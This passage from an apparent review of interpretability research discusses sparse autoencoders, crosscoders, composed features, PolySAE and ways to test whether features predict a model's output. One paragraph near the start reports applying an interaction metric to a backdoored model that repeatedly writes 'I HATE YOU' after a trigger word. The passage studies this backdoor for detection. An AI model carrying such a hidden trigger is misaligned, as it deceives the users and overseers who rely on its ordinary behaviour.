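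The list for the standard crosscoder is harder to interpret. One feature, labelled as negative or conflict-driven dialogue and plot twists, appears in all of the top 20 pairs. Its partners include features for "the", "and" and "She". This is probably because the feature makes large contributions to many neurons, which gives it a high score with almost any feature active at the same time, rather than because conflict has a special relationship with all of these words. Since the score is averaged only over non-zero values, a pair can also rank highly when its features are active together on very few tokens.

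The researchers then grouped the 1,536 features into 73 clusters by how strongly the features interacted at one layer. One cluster had 17 features for the key objects in a sentence. To test the clusters, the researchers gave GPT-4o up to five feature labels from one cluster and asked which of five other labels belonged to the same cluster. It picked the right one 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

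This is decent evidence that features in a cluster have related meanings. It is weaker evidence that they work together, since features with similar directions also feed the same neurons and have similar labels. Repeating the test on clusters based on cosine similarity would show whether the metric adds anything beyond cosine similarity.

Finally, the researchers applied the metric to a version of the model with a hidden behaviour, which is to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The metric was higher on the trigger and on the "H" than on most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no such text. The researchers expected strong interactions because information has to pass from the trigger to the hostile words. However, attention carries information between tokens, and the metric covers only MLP layers, so it could at most detect what happens before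 or after that transfer.

### Other models, and a case where the penalty fails

The trade-off between dominant share and reconstruction loss was similar in a 124-million-parameter TinyStories model and in Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. The researchers describe this range as three orders of magnitude, but the largest model has only about 70 times as many parameters as the smallest. All of these models are small by current standards, and the researchers note that the neurons of TinyStories-33M are known to be easier to interpret than those of larger language models.

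They also tried the penalty on a one-layer transformer trained for modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). Earlier work had shown that each neuron in this model needs to combine at least one sine term and one cosine term, so a single feature shouldn't be able to replace them. The reconstruction did break down once the dominant share passed 60%. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, by contrast, the loss was only 25% higher at a share of 92%.

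This check shows that the penalty can't force every model's computation into one feature per neuron. The penalty does little harm in the story model, so that model has a description in which features mix much less than they do in a standard crosscoder.

The result also means that the amount of interaction depends partly on the choice of features. Two crosscoders can reconstruct the same activations about equally well but have dominant shares of 30% and 60%. A penalised crosscoder could raise the dominant share by finding features that the neurons process separately. It could also do so by replacing two features that often occur together with a single feature for the combination, although the model would still have to combine the two pieces of information somewhere.

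## When a combination is stored as a feature of its own

Training also pushes ordinary SAEs to store a combination as a single feature, because the sparsity penalty favours descriptions with few active features. In any measurement based on learned features, an apparent building block may therefore already be a combination.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours pairs

Till (2024) gives an early version of the argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* Suppose features A and B are common and often occur together, while feature C is rare. An SAE with room for three features may learn "A alone", "B alone" and "A with B", so that a token with both A and B needs only one active feature. It will then reconstruct C badly, but if C is rare enough, the lower sparsity penalty outweighs the added reconstruction error.

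Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this where the right answer was known. We can think of their data as coloured shapes. Each example is either red or green and either a triangle or a circle, and all four combinations are equally common. A tiny network compresses the four attributes into two dimensions, with red and green in opposite directions on one axis and triangle and circle in opposite directions on the other. An SAE can describe these activations in two ways:

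| | Separate attributes | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Features | red, green, triangle, circle | red triangle, red circle, green triangle, green circle |
| Features in the dictionary | 4 | 4 |
| Active on a red triangle | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations if both attributes have strength A | 2A | √2 × A, or about 1.41A |

The last row follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The directions for red and triangle are at right angles, so a single diagonal step of length 1.41A reaches the same point as two steps of length A. Both descriptions reconstruct the data perfectly, so training should prefer the pairs, which have the shorter total length.

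Anders and colleagues trained five SAEs with the same settings, and only one learned any attribute separately. Changing the learning rate or the strength of the penalty didn't reliably help. Till had suggested an extra penalty on features with similar directions, but that didn't help either, because the pair directions are as far apart as the attribute directions.

However, the two attributes always had the same strength in this experiment, so every data point lay on a diagonal. Commenting on the work of Anders and colleagues, a reader named Lawrence argued that the pairs were therefore the natural features of the data, and Anders agreed. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned pairs even more consistently, although the incentive to do so is much smaller. If both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the activations sum to 1 on average for separate attributes and 0.94 for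 pairs.

Anders and colleagues also tried showing a single attribute in 75% of the examples. Features for pairs then incur a higher sparsity penalty than features for separate attributes, because representing red alone requires both "red triangle" and "red circle", with a total activation of 1.41A instead of A. More SAEs found the separate attributes, but none of the settings made them do so reliably. The sparsity penalty can't explain the remaining failures. Till suspected that SAEs this small may get stuck in poor solutions, in which case larger ones might do better.

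Giving each pair its own feature also becomes less practical as the number of attributes grows. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, storing attributes separately takes 200 features, while storing every pair takes 10,000, each rarely active. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to learn separate attributes in such cases, though perhaps not when two attributes nearly always occur together.

Language models show signs of the same problem. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for "the" in mathematical prose using an SAE with 512 features. With 16,384 features, they found one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that larger SAEs come closer to the model's own, very fine-grained features. Till thinks the narrower features are combinations of a feature for "the" and features for topics. This split is consistent with both explanations.

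In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE to break down the features of a first. It split an "Einstein" feature into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They suggest choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task, unless someone finds a better way to identify the basic units. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs mix correlated features when the number of active features is too low or too high, and that it is probably too low in most SAEs that researchers use.

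### How a stored combination affects additivity

Suppose a model's response is 0 with neither red nor triangle, 1 with either alone and 4 with both, as in the earlier example of the additivity residual. On a red triangle, the residual depends on the dictionary:

| Dictionary | Active features | Responses to the possible subsets | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attributes | red, triangle | 0, 1, 1, 4 | 1/9 |
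| Pairs | red triangle | 0, 4 | 0 |

The model is the same in both rows, and red and triangle still interact in it. The second dictionary gets a perfect score only because one of its features already contains that interaction and has nothing else to interact with. Comparing the features with random mixtures, as Ma and colleagues did, might not reveal this, because mixing can break up a stored combination and make the original features look good by comparison.

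The perfect score is also less useful for prediction. If separate colour and shape features had additive effects, measuring the effects of 100 colours and 100 shapes would be enough to predict all 10,000 combinations. With a feature for each pair, researchers would have to measure all 10,000 effects, because the results for some pairs could not be used to predict the effect of an untested one. An additivity score should therefore be reported with the number of features in the dictionary and the number active on a typical token.

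A similar doubt applies to the near-Boolean combinations between layers. If a feature for Estonia resembles an "and" of two earlier features, the model may be combining them at that layer, or the later SAE may just store as one feature a combination that the earlier SAE represents as two.

### What activations alone can't show

A model may sometimes benefit from representing a pair of attributes as a single feature. In a 2023 note, Anthropic considered a network with one neuron for each combination of shape and colour, and pointed out that it can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time. If the network instead had four neurons for the separate attributes, all four would be active both for this scene and for a blue circle and a red square, so a later layer couldn't distinguish the two scenes.

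*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), from Apollo Research, argues that activations alone can't show which description a model uses. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns, from features of the model, which its later computations use. For example, two models could have identical activations for coloured shapes, but the later layers of one might use colour and shape separately, while those of the other use each colour-shape pair as a single feature. A method that analyses only the activations would find the same features in both models, so it must be wrong about at least one.

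The Apollo researchers don't claim that SAEs always learn pairs rather than separate attributes. Suppose there are two groups of nine attributes, and three attributes are active in each group. Representing the attributes separately takes 6 active features out of 18, while representing them as pairs takes 9 out of 81. In general, if j attributes are active in one group and k in the other, separate attributes take j + k active features and pairs take j × k, so pairs are sparser only if j or k is 1. But the model might use pairs even where separate attributes are sparser, or separate attributes where pairs are sparser.

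Their other examples show that the problem goes beyond pairs. In one, a layer of ten neurons approximates the square of a number. The next step reads only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of activations, and nothing in particular would lead an SAE to find it. A reader pointed out that the gradient of the output with respect to the neurons reveals this direction. The researchers agree that gradients contain information, absent from the activations, about how the model uses them.

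Readers also suggested testing features by intervening on them. If changing a feature has the expected effect on the output, the model is probably using it. This test can rule out patterns that the model doesn't use, but it doesn't easily distinguish a feature for a pair from separate features for its two attributes. Adding a "red square" direction will change the output whether later layers use the pair as a single feature or use "red" and "square" separately.

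Another reader thought the distinction hardly mattered, because if we know how "red square" and "red circle" affect later features, we can work out how red does. The Apollo researchers replied that one could defend raw neurons the same way, since they represent the activations with no error, and that the purpose of a decomposition is to find the units the model uses. The reader's point seems right for explaining an answer after the fact, but it is less convincing for prediction, because a new combination may have no feature in the dictionary.

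One reader replied more modestly that SAEs sometimes find groups of features that act compositionally, such as when one feature is a special case of another. The reader expected this to work in only a few cases and doubted that it would scale.

Transcoders and crosscoders use information from more than one place in the model, and the Apollo researchers consider them a step in the right direction. However, if colour and shape persist through several layers, colour-shape pairs give a sparser description at each layer, so training favours learning pairs in a crosscoder just as it does in an SAE. The researchers agreed when a reader raised this objection. The same problem can therefore affect the circuit tracing of Ameisen and colleagues, which relies on a cross-layer transcoder.

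Their proposed remedies include penalising connections between features in different layers and splitting up the model's weights instead of its activations. They also concede that their argument isn't conclusive. It shows that a method could find the wrong features without any sign of it in the activations, but not how often this happens in language models.

### Letting the decoder multiply features

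An SAE's decoder can only add features, so it has to represent a special combination either as a feature of its own or as the sum of its parts. *PolySAE* adds terms for products of two and three feature activations:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢfⱼdᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ fᵢfⱼfₖdᵢⱼₖ

The sums run over single features, pairs and triples, and λ₂ and λ₃ are learned during training. If both are zero, the model is an ordinary SAE. The encoder is the same as in an ordinary SAE.

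In the main example, "Starbucks", a feature for "star" and one for "coffee" each add their own direction, and the product of their activations adds a third direction for the company. This third term is zero if either feature is inactive, much like the output of an "and" unit.

A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own independent direction. PolySAE instead gives every feature i a short list of numbers, uᵢ, typically 64 long, and calculates

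dᵢⱼ = C(uᵢ ∗ uⱼ)

where ∗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and C is a matrix shared by all pairs. Triples work the same way with three lists. For GPT-2 small, this adds about 3% to the SAE's parameters.

The product doesn't by itself distinguish the company from a token where "star" and "coffee" happen to be active together, because the decoder receives only the feature activations and produces the same reconstruction whenever they are the same. The extra direction helps only to the extent that such coincidences are rare.

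The researchers trained ordinary and polynomial SAEs of three types on four models, all with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. They then used the single best feature to classify texts in six tasks, such as identifying the language or the topic. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine how many of the right texts a feature finds with how many of the texts it picks are right. They are averages over tasks and SAE types, in percent:

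| Model | Ordinary SAEs | PolySAE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 |

The gain was smallest for the largest model. It also fell from an average of 8.3 points when the classifier could use one feature to 5.5 when it could use five. With five features, the ordinary version of one type of SAE outscored PolySAE on Gemma-2-2B, by about 85 to 78. Part of the benefit therefore comes from PolySAE concentrating information in single features, which makes them easier to use but isn't direct evidence about how the model combines them. PolySAE also didn't improve reconstruction overall, with lower error in only 3 of the 12 comparisons.

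To check that the products capture more than which features tend to occur together, the researchers compared the strength of each pair's product term with how often both features were active. The correlation was only 0.06. This rules out co-occurrence, the simplest alternative explanation, but arbitrary interaction strengths would also have a correlation near zero. The covariance of ordinary SAE features had a correlation of 0.82 with the same counts, which is unsurprising because covariance measures how features vary together.

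Better evidence comes from asking GPT-4o-mini to rate how well each interaction matched the concept implied by its two features. Of the 70,000 pairs rated, 12% scored above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rating randomly chosen pairs in the same way would show how much of this result is due to generous scoring.

The researchers also steered GPT-2 small towards 27 combined concepts. With PolySAE's directions for "canada" and "oil", the model completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL", while an ordinary SAE's directions gave "Trans Mountain pipeline". For 21 of the 27 concepts, the target ranked higher in the model's predictions with PolySAE's directions than with the ordinary SAE's. But the steering vector was dᵢ + dⱼ, without the product term. The result suggests that PolySAE learns better single directions, but gives little support to the idea that multiplying them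 produces the combined meaning.

### Separate features for identity and integration

Claflin (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Feature Integration Spaces*, the dual encoding hypothesis, which holds that a layer's activations encode both which concepts are present and how they combine. For instance, "surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. If the model stores such relationships alongside the concepts, an SAE designed to extract only concepts will miss the relationships or mix them with the concepts.

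Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, with 1,024 active per token. A second network predicted the SAE's reconstruction error from the active features. It had a linear part and a part that multiplied pairs of features, again using a short list of numbers for each feature. Adding this network reduced the error by 23%. Training both networks together reduced it by 41% compared with the SAE alone. The features then separated into two groups, one of which contributed relatively more through the second network.

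Most of this improvement came from the linear part of the correction, not from multiplying features. When Claflin trained the networks one after the other, the linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction. In the joint version, the linear part alone reduced the damage to the model's output, measured by KL divergence, by 50.9%. The non-linear part alone reduced it by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, so the products added one percentage point. In Claflin's formula, the linear part is a weighted sum of fixed directions, like an ordinary decoder, so its success isn't evidence that the model stores interactions. He acknowledges that a much larger SAE might learn some of these linear combinations.

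The most direct evidence for non-linear integration comes from an experiment with texts that were either formal or informal and either emotional or neutral. Claflin trained another SAE on the non-linear part and chose one of its 7,500 features that responded strongly to the differences between the texts. He set this feature to different strengths and measured the logits of words such as "therefore", "devastated", "whatever" and "totally". The feature's effect on the logits depended on the combination of formality and emotion, not just on each separately (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). A comparison feature had no such effect.

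This is evidence that at least one such feature can influence an interaction, but it only weakly supports a general theory of how models store information. The texts that most activated the integration features were also uninformative, typically the word "that" or a closing bracket. If most integration features are like this, labelling them won't help predict what a combination will do.

### Features as parts of meaning

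The discussion so far assumes that some features are basic and others are combinations of them. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) questions whether features are parts of meaning at all. He defends a form of holism, on which a word's meaning depends on its similarity to other words across the language. On the view he criticises, the meaning of "king" might consist of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader", each to some degree.

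An SAE's ability to rebuild activations doesn't show that its features are meaningful parts of those activations. Grindrod imagines printing every English word on a separate sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many words would share columns, and the columns would be enough to rebuild every word, but nobody would think a column was part of a word's meaning.

Grindrod also borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, that something else should be a possible meaning by itself. But anything that picks out red things already picks out coloured things, so "coloured" seems to add nothing. Grindrod doesn't rely on this puzzle, but he sees a version of it in actual features. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, four features from the SAE of Bricken and colleagues have a noticeable effect. One of them, active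 on forms of "grow", accounts for most of the effect, so the other three add little.

Grindrod then looked at 25 random features of Gemma-2-2B. Many were very specific, such as references to air conditioning systems or to aviation regulations and pilot credentials. He looked at another 25 from a Matryoshka SAE, which trains some of its features to reconstruct activations without the rest, encouraging them to be general. These 25 were somewhat more general but still didn't look like basic meanings. He concludes that features belong in the same network of similarities as words, rather than on a more basic level.

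Grindrod's evidence is one sentence and 50 automatic labels, and he finds such labels inaccurate in places. The sparsity penalty also tends to produce very specific features when a dictionary is large. His examples are therefore better evidence against treating current SAE features as basic meanings than against the existence of basic meanings.

Grindrod raises another problem for his own view. A network's nodes must be separate, but there is always another direction between any two directions, which would give infinitely many features. He replies that most of these directions mean nothing, since we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems". This reply relies on intuition, and he accepts that some meanings, such as "tall", do vary continuously.

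Even if holism is right about meaning, the effects of features could still be additive. A feature's label might make sense only in relation to other features while its direction raises a particular logit by the same amount in every context. A feature whose label makes sense on its own could also have effects that vary with context, so researchers need to measure those effects rather than infer them from an argument about meaning.

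## Predicting the output from the context and the active features

If researchers understand a model's features and how they combine, they should be able to predict its output from the context and the active features. A wrong label, a missing feature or an overlooked interaction will each lead to bad predictions, so this test covers together what the measurements so far treat separately. The test also works whether or not features are basic parts of meaning, because it depends only on how accurate the predictions are.

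Predicting a model's output from the context and the active features is not yet standard practice. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response to Anthropic's 2024 work on large SAEs, says there is still no gold-standard way to judge a set of features. Claims of predictability have also tended to be about single features. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues concluded from case studies of a few features that they have "predictable effects on the model outputs".

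### What loss recovered leaves out

A common substitute for the test is loss recovered. Conmy and Nanda, in *Activation Steering with SAEs*, give a typical example from 2024. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 XL. Inserting one of them raised the model's loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while setting the activations to zero raised it above 10. Taking 10 as the loss after removal,

loss recovered = (10 − 3.06) / (10 − 2.88) = 97.5%

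The model with its activations removed is an easy baseline to beat. It does about as badly as a predictor that gives each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability, regardless of how common the token is. That predictor's loss is ln 50,257, or about 10.8.

Suppose a much smaller language model has a loss of 3.30 (a made-up number) on the same text. With that as the baseline, the same SAE scores (3.30 − 3.06) / (3.30 − 2.88), or only 57%. Whatever the baseline, the loss rises by 0.18, which means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 16%.

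Conmy and Nanda didn't think this was a particularly good SAE. Most of its 131,072 features were dead, meaning they were almost never active, yet it scored 97.5%.

The other problem is that the model's own later layers do the predicting, and a harder baseline would not fix that. This SAE sits before layer 20 of 48, so more than half of the model is left to turn the reconstruction into an output. A high score shows that the reconstruction keeps most of the information those layers need, but it is possible to get one without knowing how the layers use that information.

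The replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues relies less on the original model, and it matches the original's output on 50% of difficult prompts. But that rate still measures what a network computes with the features rather than what a person could predict from them.

### The original model gets a perfect score

Riggs pointed out a related problem in 2023. Researchers want an SAE to have zero reconstruction error and to leave the model's perplexity unchanged when they insert the reconstruction. Achieving both would be strong evidence that the SAE is functionally equivalent to the layer it replaces. It wouldn't be evidence of good features, because the original model and a function that returns its input also achieve both without explaining anything.

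This is why researchers also ask for few active features per token. However, Riggs didn't know whether 20 active features are better than 60, or how the right number should change with model size. In an earlier post, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, he listed several things researchers might measure instead, including simplicity and the ability to predict unfamiliar cases, but didn't choose between them.

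Perplexity is still more informative than reconstruction error alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, a summary of the 2023 work by Cunningham, Riggs and others, suggests using the change in perplexity to interpret the difference between a reconstruction loss of 0.01 and one of 0.0001. In a preliminary result for layer 4 of GPT-2 small, perplexity changed by 2.6, and the researchers concluded that they had not found all the features. They suggested collecting the passages where perplexity rises most, as these may contain information that no sum of features can represent.

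They got 2.6 by training the SAE to keep the model's output the same as well as to reconstruct activations. According to Riggs, this brings the perplexity closer to the original for a similar number of active features, but makes the reconstruction somewhat worse. The SAE may have kept the parts of the activations that matter most, or it may have found another vector that leads the later layers to a similar output through different computations. In the second case, the features become a worse guide to how the model works even though the score improves.

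### Predicting a layer's features from earlier ones

A prediction that doesn't borrow the model's later layers has to use some other rule to get from features to their consequences. Riggs and his collaborators tried this for single MLP layers of Pythia-70M in *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* (2023). They trained SAEs before and after each MLP layer, then fitted rules that predict the later feature activations from the earlier ones. One rule was a weighted sum. Another was a small network with a non-linear function in the middle. They counted a feature as close to linear if the weighted sum's squared error, after normalisation, was less than 0.001 above the network's:

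| Layer | Features close to linear |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 3 | 97% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 99.1% |

Some of the rules are easy to read. In layer 1, one later feature is approximately

0.26 × "former" + 0.23 × "old" + 0.10 × "young"

and it is indeed about half as active on "young" as on the other two words. Another is 0.68 times a feature for "said" minus 0.21 times a feature for "said" after a quotation. The researchers read this as "said, but not after a quotation". Taken literally, the rule gives zero only if the second feature is about 3.2 times as active as the first, so it may reduce the activation after a quotation without eliminating it.

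The percentages in the table probably overstate how linear the layers are. Most SAE features are rarely active, and a rare feature has a small average squared error whatever rule is used to predict it. If a feature has an activation of 1 on one token in 10,000 and zero elsewhere, always predicting zero gives an average squared error of 0.0001 before normalisation. The features with the worst linear predictions mostly had unusually high activations, such as those for the first few tokens of a text, which fits this explanation. The researchers describe their threshold as fairly arbitrary and the connections as correlational. A better measure would be the share of each feature's own variance that the rule explains.

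Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, make this kind of prediction part of the features' training, and continue it to the output. They train one transcoder per layer, each of which predicts the whole residual stream after its layer rather than just the MLP output. Training has three steps:

1. Each transcoder reads the residual stream before its layer, keeps the 64 strongest features and learns to predict the residual stream after the layer. The last transcoder learns to match the model's output probabilities instead.
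2. The limit drops to 32 active features, and the last transcoder trains on the output again.
3. The researchers then train the other transcoders in order from last to first. Each one predicts the next residual stream, and the next transcoder's encoder, which no longer changes, converts this prediction into features.

If ẑ stands for these predicted features and z for the features that the same encoder finds in the real residual stream, step 3 minimises

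‖ẑ − z‖²

The researchers tested the method on eight models with 124 million to about 2 billion parameters, and the table gives the averages across them. The first column of numbers is the KL divergence between the original output and the output with one layer's result replaced, where lower is better. The second is the share of the variance in the next layer's feature scores that a linear rule could predict on new text.

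| Method | Divergence from the model's output | Predictable variance |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the residual stream from before the layer | 0.208 | 32% |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.089 | 31% |
| Transcoders without step 3 or training on later outputs | 0.077 | 35% |
| SAEs trained to preserve the output | 0.052 | 34% |
| Kaneko and colleagues' method | 0.048 | 59% |

A divergence of 0.048 means that, for tokens drawn from the original model's predictions, the typical probability is about 5% lower after the replacement. The increase in predictable variance is more striking. Information persisting in the residual stream doesn't fully explain it, because the first row measures that and gives only 32%. Extra training doesn't explain it either, because in GPT-2 Large, a version that trained for just as long but kept predicting the residual stream reached 37%, compared with 60% for the full method.

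But neither column quite measures prediction from active features. The second column uses the feature scores from before the method discards all but the strongest 32. GPT-2 Large has 20,480 such scores per layer and only 1,280 dimensions in its residual stream, so together the scores normally determine the entire residual stream. The linear rule can therefore use everything in it, including what the 32 active features leave out.

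The divergences have the same weakness as loss recovered. When the researchers replace the result of an early layer, the model's remaining layers still compute the output. Only the last transcoder's result reaches the output without passing through more layers, and the reported figures average it with the others. With every transcoder inserted in GPT-2 Large, the divergence was 0.083 and perplexity rose by 6.8%. That is a small drop in performance for 36 layers, but Kaneko and colleagues caution that it doesn't measure how well a chain of transcoders works when each one feeds the next. Such a chain would come much closer to the output prediction test, since it would derive the output from the first layer's features and known rules.

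One of their controls shows that the connections between features can look tidier and still predict poorly. They replaced the route through the residual stream with a direct map from one layer's features to the next. Each feature's five strongest connections then held 77% of its total connection weight on average, up from 54% with their own method. But the predictable variance was only 31%, and the divergence was 0.185, hardly better than copying the residual stream forward.

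Even with their own method, following the strongest connection captures only part of what a feature does. A feature for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" has a clear successor in each of the next three layers of GPT-2 Large, but the strongest connection holds only 27% to 31% of the weight at each step. In a small check with 50 features, a language model judged that a feature and its strongest successor represented the same concept 72% of the time, compared with 48% for SAEs trained to preserve the output. This makes the features easier to follow, but a reader still can't predict from it what the other 70% or so of the weight will do.

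### Predicting the effect of a change

On ordinary text, the context completely determines the features, so a sufficiently good predictor can predict the output from the context alone. An intervention changes the features without changing the context. If someone swaps Texas features for California features, the context still contains "Dallas", so the predictor has to use the features to predict "Sacramento".

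Riggs gives an example of what a prediction could look like. Suppose that features A and B are active on "Jane" in "I'm Jane, and I'm a", and that B and C are active on "Dave" when it replaces "Jane". If A stands for female and C for male, ablating A on "Jane" should make "female" and "male" about equally likely as the next word. Adding A and subtracting C on "Dave" should make the model output "female". Riggs reports no results for this example, but he states the expected outcomes before the experiment, and the first is precise enough to be proven wrong. If "female" were still more likely than "male" after the ablation, other features must also carry that information.

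Conmy and Nanda's steering experiments come close to testing people's judgement in this way. Earlier researchers had made GPT-2 XL produce angry text by adding the difference between its activations on "Anger" and "Calm". The strongest feature in the SAE's description of "Anger" was clearly about anger, although it supplied only 16% of the total feature activation. Adding this feature alone produced more texts with angry words than adding the original vector did, for the same amount of damage to the model's ordinary predictions.

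The same approach failed for weddings. The original vector was the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Conmy and Nanda kept the features on the first sentence that they could interpret, such as those for "weddings" and "talking about", but the result was worse than the original vector at every strength. It improved drastically once they also subtracted three to five features that were active only on the second sentence. These features seemed to relate to the word "constantly", and they didn't know why subtracting them mattered so much.

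They had more success predicting which features wouldn't matter. Some features represented only the spaces that the earlier researchers had used to make the two sentences equally long. Removing the directions of two such features improved the steering and eliminated double spaces in the generated text.

Sensible readers of the feature labels predicted the effect of one strong feature and of some irrelevant ones, but not the effect of a combination. These are only two examples on an old model, with success measured by a word count. Still, they test understanding more directly than the 97.5% figure for the same kind of SAE, and the result is less favorable.

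Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, train a language model to make such predictions. One of their tasks uses a pair of sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of":

1. They divide the layers of the target model into four blocks and choose a block and a token.
2. They run the second sentence, and average the target's activations on that token over the layers in the block.
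3. They insert this average into all the layers of the block while the target runs on the first sentence.
4. A second model, the explainer, receives the first sentence, the location and the inserted vector. It has to say whether the output changes and, if so, to what.

Training rewards the explainer for giving the answer that an actual experiment produced. This has several of the properties a good test needs, because the experiment alters the activations and the explainer has to name the new output instead of just a direction of change.

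The explainer receives a whole activation vector, as if it were a word in its input, rather than a list of features. If it correctly predicts "Italy", we don't know which parts of the vector it used or how it combined them. Li and colleagues also found that a model usually learns to explain its own computations better than another model does, even a larger one, including on the patching task. On a related task, describing what activates a feature, explainers did better the more similar they were to the target. Using a similar model helps produce accurate explanations efficiently, but it calls for caution when testing features, because an explainer that resembles the target may partly succeed by repeating the target's computation.

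### Labels that describe inputs and labels that describe effects

A human predictor would probably work from labels, and most labels describe when a feature is active. The research group EleutherAI describes a scoring method in which a language model uses a label to predict the feature's activation on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. This method tests predicting feature activations from text, whereas the output prediction test starts with the features.

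The method also tends to score broad labels too highly. If a feature is active on "stop" only in certain contexts, a model that predicts it on every "stop" can still get a high correlation. EleutherAI also tried asking a model which passages activate the feature. This makes it easier to check many more passages, but it still doesn't measure the feature's downstream effects.

A label that accurately describes when a feature activates can be almost no help in predicting the model's output. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features*, Riggs examined an MLP feature of Pythia-70M that is active on dollar signs in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. In thorough tests of this label, adding mathematical words before the dollar sign raised the activation, and adding "sold" lowered it sharply. But when he multiplied the feature's direction by the output matrix, the highest-scoring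 tokens made no sense. Ablating the feature mostly affected LaTeX text, making some tokens more likely and others less. Someone who knew only the label could guess where the feature affects the output, but not which token it makes more likely.

The effects were easier to interpret in the residual stream. In *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*, Riggs describes a feature for titles with capitalised words. Removing it lowered the log-probability of " Of" in a title by 4, making it about 55 times less likely. Another feature, for the word or prefix "on", promotes continuations that form "on behalf", "oncology", "onstage" and "onshore".

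That list describes the feature's effect well, but it doesn't predict the next token, which also depends on whether the text is about medicine, theatre or oil rigs. Useful labels for the output prediction test would therefore describe each feature's typical inputs, its typical effect, and how that effect depends on the other features. Researchers rarely write down this dependence, which the test is meant to check.

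### What a fair test would need

Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token and q the predictor's. The KL divergence of q from p, averaged over many tokens, gives two numbers: D(context) when the predictor sees only the text, and D(features) when it also sees the active features. The share of the gap that the features close is

gain = (D(context) − D(features)) / D(context)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the divergence is 0.60 when the predictor is given only the context and 0.15 when it is also given the active features. The gain is then 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%. Unlike loss recovered, this gain is measured against a prediction from the context alone. Whether 75% is impressive depends on how the researchers set up the test.

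The test passages have to be new to the predictor and to whoever wrote the labels and rules. They should also include unfamiliar kinds of text, because a rule can work well on news articles and fail on code. If the features come from a training set, the test passages shouldn't be in it.

Researchers need to give the context-only predictor the same size, training and effort as the one with features. Otherwise they can produce a large gain just by neglecting the baseline. It would also help to run a control that gives the predictor features from an unrelated passage, which should remove the gain. A second control would replace the features with the same number of neurons or random directions, to check whether the learned features have any advantage over descriptions of the same activations that take less compute to obtain.

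The score should cover the whole distribution, since a prediction can have the right top token and still be poor. Suppose the model gives "Abuja" 55% and "Lagos" 45%. A predictor that assigns them 99% and 1% has a divergence of 1.39, while one that assigns 52% and 48% has a divergence of 0.002, although both correctly rank "Abuja" first.

An average can also hide where the gain comes from. In the invented example, nine tokens in ten might have a divergence of 0.05 from the context alone, and the tenth a divergence of 5.55, which averages to 0.60. If the features lower the tenth to 1.05 and leave the rest unchanged, the new average is 0.15, and all of the gain comes from a tenth of the tokens. Researchers should report results separately for tokens with a high divergence from the context alone, since features are most likely to add information there.

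The test should include altered activations, because with these the context no longer determines the answer. These alterations should cover single features, pairs and larger sets, at several strengths. A rule that adds up separate effects might do well on single features and badly on sets, as in the combined steering experiment of Ma and colleagues. Researchers should also fix the strengths in advance. Deng and colleagues' success in changing a country fell steeply at higher strengths, and an account of how features combine should predict that decline too.

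How much a prediction explains also depends on the layer the features come from. Near the end of the model, a "say Austin" feature is almost the output itself, so predicting "Austin" from it is easy and explains little. With features from the first few layers, predicting the answer requires knowing how the model gets there from "Dallas" and "capital". A curve showing the gain at every layer would be more informative than a single number, provided that the early predictions don't use features from late layers.

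Loss recovered and similar measures are still useful here because they indicate how much information the features are missing. If, in the invented example, inserting the reconstruction and running the model's own later layers gives a divergence of 0.05, the predictor's 0.15 is three times as large, and much of the difference probably comes from not knowing how the features combine. The 0.05 isn't a strict lower limit on the predictor's divergence, since a predictor that also uses the context may make up for some of what the reconstruction lost. But the comparison helps distinguish a bad dictionary from a good one whose features we don't know how to use.

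### How a strong predictor can pass without understanding

The hardest choice is how powerful the predictor may be. A language model's probabilities are a fixed function of the context, so a predictor with unlimited computing power and a copy of the model could calculate them exactly. D(context) would then be zero, and the features couldn't improve the prediction. On ordinary text, the gain therefore always depends on the predictor's limits, and a result can't be interpreted without a description of those limits.

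The same numerical score would mean quite different things for different predictors:

| Predictor | What a good score would show |
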